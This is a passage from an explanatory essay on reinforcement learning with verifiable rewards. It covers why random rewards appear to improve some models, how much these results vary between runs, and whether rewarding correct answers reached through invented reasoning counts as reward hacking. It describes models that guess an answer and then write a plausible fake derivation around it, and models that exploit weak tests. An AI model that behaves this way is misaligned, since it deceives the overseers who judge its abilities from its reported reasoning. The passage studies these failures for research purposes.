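In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report that random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models, where memorised test questions are an unlikely cause of the gains. They reject the clipping explanation because, in their analysis, clipping makes a model's responses less varied but provides no useful signal about which ones are better. They suggest that random rewards harm a more accurate model less because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. That explains why a strong model might escape harm, but it explains less clearly why the model would improve.

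Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether the quality of the responses was enough to explain the gains. They trained two versions of an OLMo model, saved at different points in its initial training, on the same responses with the same random rewards. On one set of responses, the later version gained an average of 13.7 points on newly generated arithmetic problems, and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since the responses and rewards were identical, the difference must have come from the models.

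In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In one run, the model's accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never rose above 23%. An instruction to do mathematics seems to be enough to bring out behaviour that random updates can then strengthen.

These results depend heavily on chance. In one group of 16 runs, the model began at 13.5% and its best run ended at 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Reporting the best run of 16 is like reporting pass@16. The variation also reduces the conflict with Wu and colleagues, who found no reliable gain on new arithmetic problems, because a small average gain with very large gains in a few runs is not reliable either.

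Memorised questions are therefore a good explanation for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but not for every gain from random rewards. The effect depends on the task as well as the model. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that these rewards helped a Llama model on two types of logic puzzle but not on the others it tested.

### A lucky success for the researchers

A researcher who trains a Qwen model with a new reward and sees its score rise by 20 points may be wrong to credit the reward, even though the improvement is real. The next model trained with it may not improve at all. Shao and colleagues tested two recently published training methods on a wider range of models. Both consistently improved Qwen models but often failed to improve the others.

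The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several families of models and including random rewards as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. If the new reward raises the score by 22 points and random rewards raise it by 21, little of the gain is due to the new reward. Both would need many runs because the results vary so much.

### Is a lucky answer a case of reward hacking?

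Researchers disagree about whether rewarding a right answer reached by bad reasoning counts as reward hacking. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ContextRL*, say that it does. To address this, they give the checker a complete worked solution to compare with the response.

In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) also blames the reward. If only the final answer counts, a model that finds it by a shortcut and makes up a justification earns the full reward. Xu calls such a model a "clever slacker". Because the sound derivation and the invented one earn the same reward, a very small change in the reward can switch the model from one to the other. Even a small bonus for good reasoning could therefore lead the model to choose the sound derivation.

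Others use "reward hacking" more narrowly, to mean exploiting errors in the check itself. Gupta and Joshi describe a survey that presents RLVR as practically free of reward hacking because a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Another survey they describe presents RLVR's main weakness as rewarding answers without checking the reasoning. These claims are partly about different problems. But the first is too optimistic even under the narrower definition, because models do exploit weak tests.

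Gupta and Joshi say that the label depends on what the designer intended. Accepting 1/4 from someone who cancelled the sixes in 16/64 is correct if the checker is meant to test the final answer, but an error if it is meant to test the reasoning.

Whether the model can repeat the trick also matters, just as systematic errors in a checker do more harm than random ones. A single mistaken derivation that happens to end at the right number is not an exploit. But if a model has learned to guess the answer and write a plausible derivation around it, and this works on many questions, "reward hacking" seems a fair description. The choice of term also affects the statistics, because a laboratory that counts only tampering and loopholes could truthfully report almost no reward hacking in a model that often reaches correct answers by bad arguments.

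For a designer, the name is less important than where the fault lies, because that determines what to test and what to change:

| | What is at fault | Does the success repeat? | Test that exposes it | Change that helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky success | The theory or the reasoning | Only where the wrong theory happens to fit | A case where the right and wrong theories give different results | More varied tasks, or grading the reasoning |
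| Wrong learned goal (CoinRun) | Training levels on which two goals always coincide | Yes in training, but only by accident once the goals separate | Moving the coin | Moving the coin in some training levels |
| Reward hacking (CoastRunners) | The scoring | Yes, until someone changes the scoring | A separate measure of the real aim, such as finishing the race | Rewarding the real aim |
| Random reward (Qwen) | The belief that the reward taught the skill | Varies between models, tasks and runs | New questions, other models and a random-reward control | Crediting a reward only with what it adds to the control |
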